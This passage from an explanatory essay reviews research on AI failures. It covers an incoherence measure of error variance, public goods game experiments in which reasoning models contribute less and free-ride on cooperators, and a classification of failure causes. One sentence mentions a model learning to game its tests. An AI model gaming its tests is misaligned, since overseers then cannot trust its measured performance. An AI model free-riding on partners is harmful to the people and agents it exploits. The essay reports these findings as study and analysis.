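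Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested the idea on AI models with Sohl-Dickstein's help. They used the same split of error into squared bias and variance that explains why simple rules can beat flexible ones on small samples. Here the variance comes from asking one model the same question at least 30 times. A model that always picks the same wrong answer has only bias, and one whose wrong answers keep changing has a lot of variance. They define incoherence as

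$$\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, regardless of how large the error is. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 6 and a variance of 4, and a large one has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 3. The large model is more incoherent, at 75% compared with 40%, but its total error is 4 instead of 10.

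In a family of Qwen models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. A developer who selected for accuracy would therefore keep the larger model even where its errors were less consistent.

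The results for length were clearer. On science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning or the number of actions they took. Harder questions take longer, which partly explains this, but even among answers to the same question, the longer ones were more incoherent, though about equally accurate. When Hägele and colleagues raised the reasoning limit, accuracy improved and incoherence fell slightly in most models, so longer reasoning was not harmful in itself.

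Inconsistent errors are also easier to fix. Averaging four independent answers divides the variance by four, which would cut the large model's error in the example from 4 to 1.75 and the small model's only from 10 to 7. However, averaging cannot reverse an action the model has already taken, such as deleting a file.

Most of these tasks had clear right answers, so they provide little evidence about models that have learned the wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues expect consistent errors to dominate when training rewards the wrong thing, for example when a model learns to game its tests.

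### Reasoning models in public goods games

A model can also end up with less even when its reasoning has no obvious mistake. In a public goods game, each player chooses how much to contribute to a common fund, which grows and is then split equally among all players, including those who contributed nothing. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of one model play for 15 rounds. Each player received 20 tokens per round, and the fund grew by a factor of 1.6. Because the fund was split seven ways, each token contributed returned only 0.23 tokens to the player who gave it, but 1.6 to the group.

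Players could choose between a group with no sanctions and one whose members could reward or punish each other. A member could spend 1 token to raise another member's earnings by 1 token or cut them by 3. Players received a further 20 tokens per round for this purpose. Counting those tokens, each player earned 52 per round if everyone contributed fully and 40 if nobody contributed. If one player contributed nothing and six others contributed fully, the free-rider would earn about 67 and the others about 47 each.

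| Model | Type | Average contribution | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Ordinary | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary | 14.9 | 41.4 |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.2 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, high setting | Reasoning | 12.6 | 37.0 |

Ordinary models contributed more in every case, but their earnings overlapped with those of the reasoning models. GPT-4o-mini contributed generously and still earned less than o1-preview. o3-mini on its high setting earned less than players would if nobody contributed, perhaps because it punished so often. Each punishment destroyed 4 tokens in total. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini on its high setting come from single runs, while the others are averages over five.

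These models differ in much more than reasoning. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, isolated the effect of reasoning by changing only how GPT-4o reached its decision. In a single round with four players and a fund that doubled, GPT-4o cooperated 96% of the time when it answered directly, but 33% of the time when it had to reason in 15 steps first. Asking it to reconsider its first decision also cut cooperation by more than half.

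They also compared ordinary and reasoning models from four developers. Cooperation fell from 96% with GPT-4o to 20% with o1, and from 100% to 2% between two versions of Google's Gemini. With extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cooperation fell only from 99% to 93%, so reasoning does not always reduce cooperation much.

Cooperating less is not always a failure. In a single round, a player gets back only half of what it contributes, so a player that cares only about its own payoff should keep everything. But this hurts the group. If four players start with 100 points each, they end up with 200 each if everyone contributes everything, and only 100 each if no one contributes. A single free-rider among three cooperators would get 250, while the cooperators would get 150 each.

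Li and Shirado found both effects when they varied the mix of models in groups that played for ten rounds. Groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of four players using o1, a reasoning model, earned 740. But in groups that contained both models, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o cooperated less as the game went on.

Which model survives depends on what selection compares. If it compares players within a group, the free-riders win. If it compares whole groups of identical players, the cooperators win. In between, suppose each partner is a copy of the player with probability $r$ and otherwise comes at random from the population. For every point at stake, a player that always cooperates then earns

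$$1.5r - 0.5$$

more than one that never does. Cooperators spread only if $r$ is above 1/3. A company that runs many copies of one model together might easily exceed that, while an open market where strangers' agents meet might not.

The instructions may have made cooperation look less worthwhile than it was. Li and Shirado told the models only that "future interactions are uncertain", so a player could not know that its generosity might be repaid later. In experiments with people who knew they would probably meet the same partner again, groups with higher test scores cooperated more. Both studies also used models from 2024 and early 2025, and developers have since changed how they train reasoning models.

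### Lack of ability, wrong habits and bad joint results

These failures have three different causes, which we can often tell apart by what makes the failure go away.

| Cause | Example | What improves the result |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of ability | Judging a bet by its outcome | A more capable model |
| Wrong habit | Writing "fonder" when told to write "heavy" | Different instructions, examples or training |
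| Correct reasoning towards a bad joint result | Keeping one's points in a single public goods game | Different payoffs, rules or partners |

Lack of ability can explain a larger model's failure even when smaller models score higher. The small models in Hindsight Neglect were no better at judging bets. They scored higher because they guessed, and guessing beats a method that reliably gives the wrong answer. Lack of ability probably also explains the inconsistent errors that Hägele and colleagues measured on hard questions, since those models knew more than smaller ones but could not apply their knowledge reliably.

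The fruit questions and the false birthday paradox show wrong habits, because the models could clearly count to two. The grade predictions do too, since a few examples were enough to make the models rely on hours of study again. In the imitation argument's terms, the better answer was among the model's options, but the model did not choose it. Hakim's results would be another example if long answers cause the errors.

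The cause of some failures is unclear. A model may fail the logic puzzles because they are too long for it to keep track of, or because it tends to second-guess its answers. On the image questions, answering step by step corrected fewer than half of the larger models' errors, and nobody knows what caused the rest.

The cause of a failure also affects whether selection removes it. Lack of ability and wrong habits lower a model's own score, so developers who test for them have a reason to train them away, as they apparently did with Hindsight Neglect. But free-riding raises a model's payoff above that of the partners it exploits, so selection that compares individual players will keep it unless the rules change.
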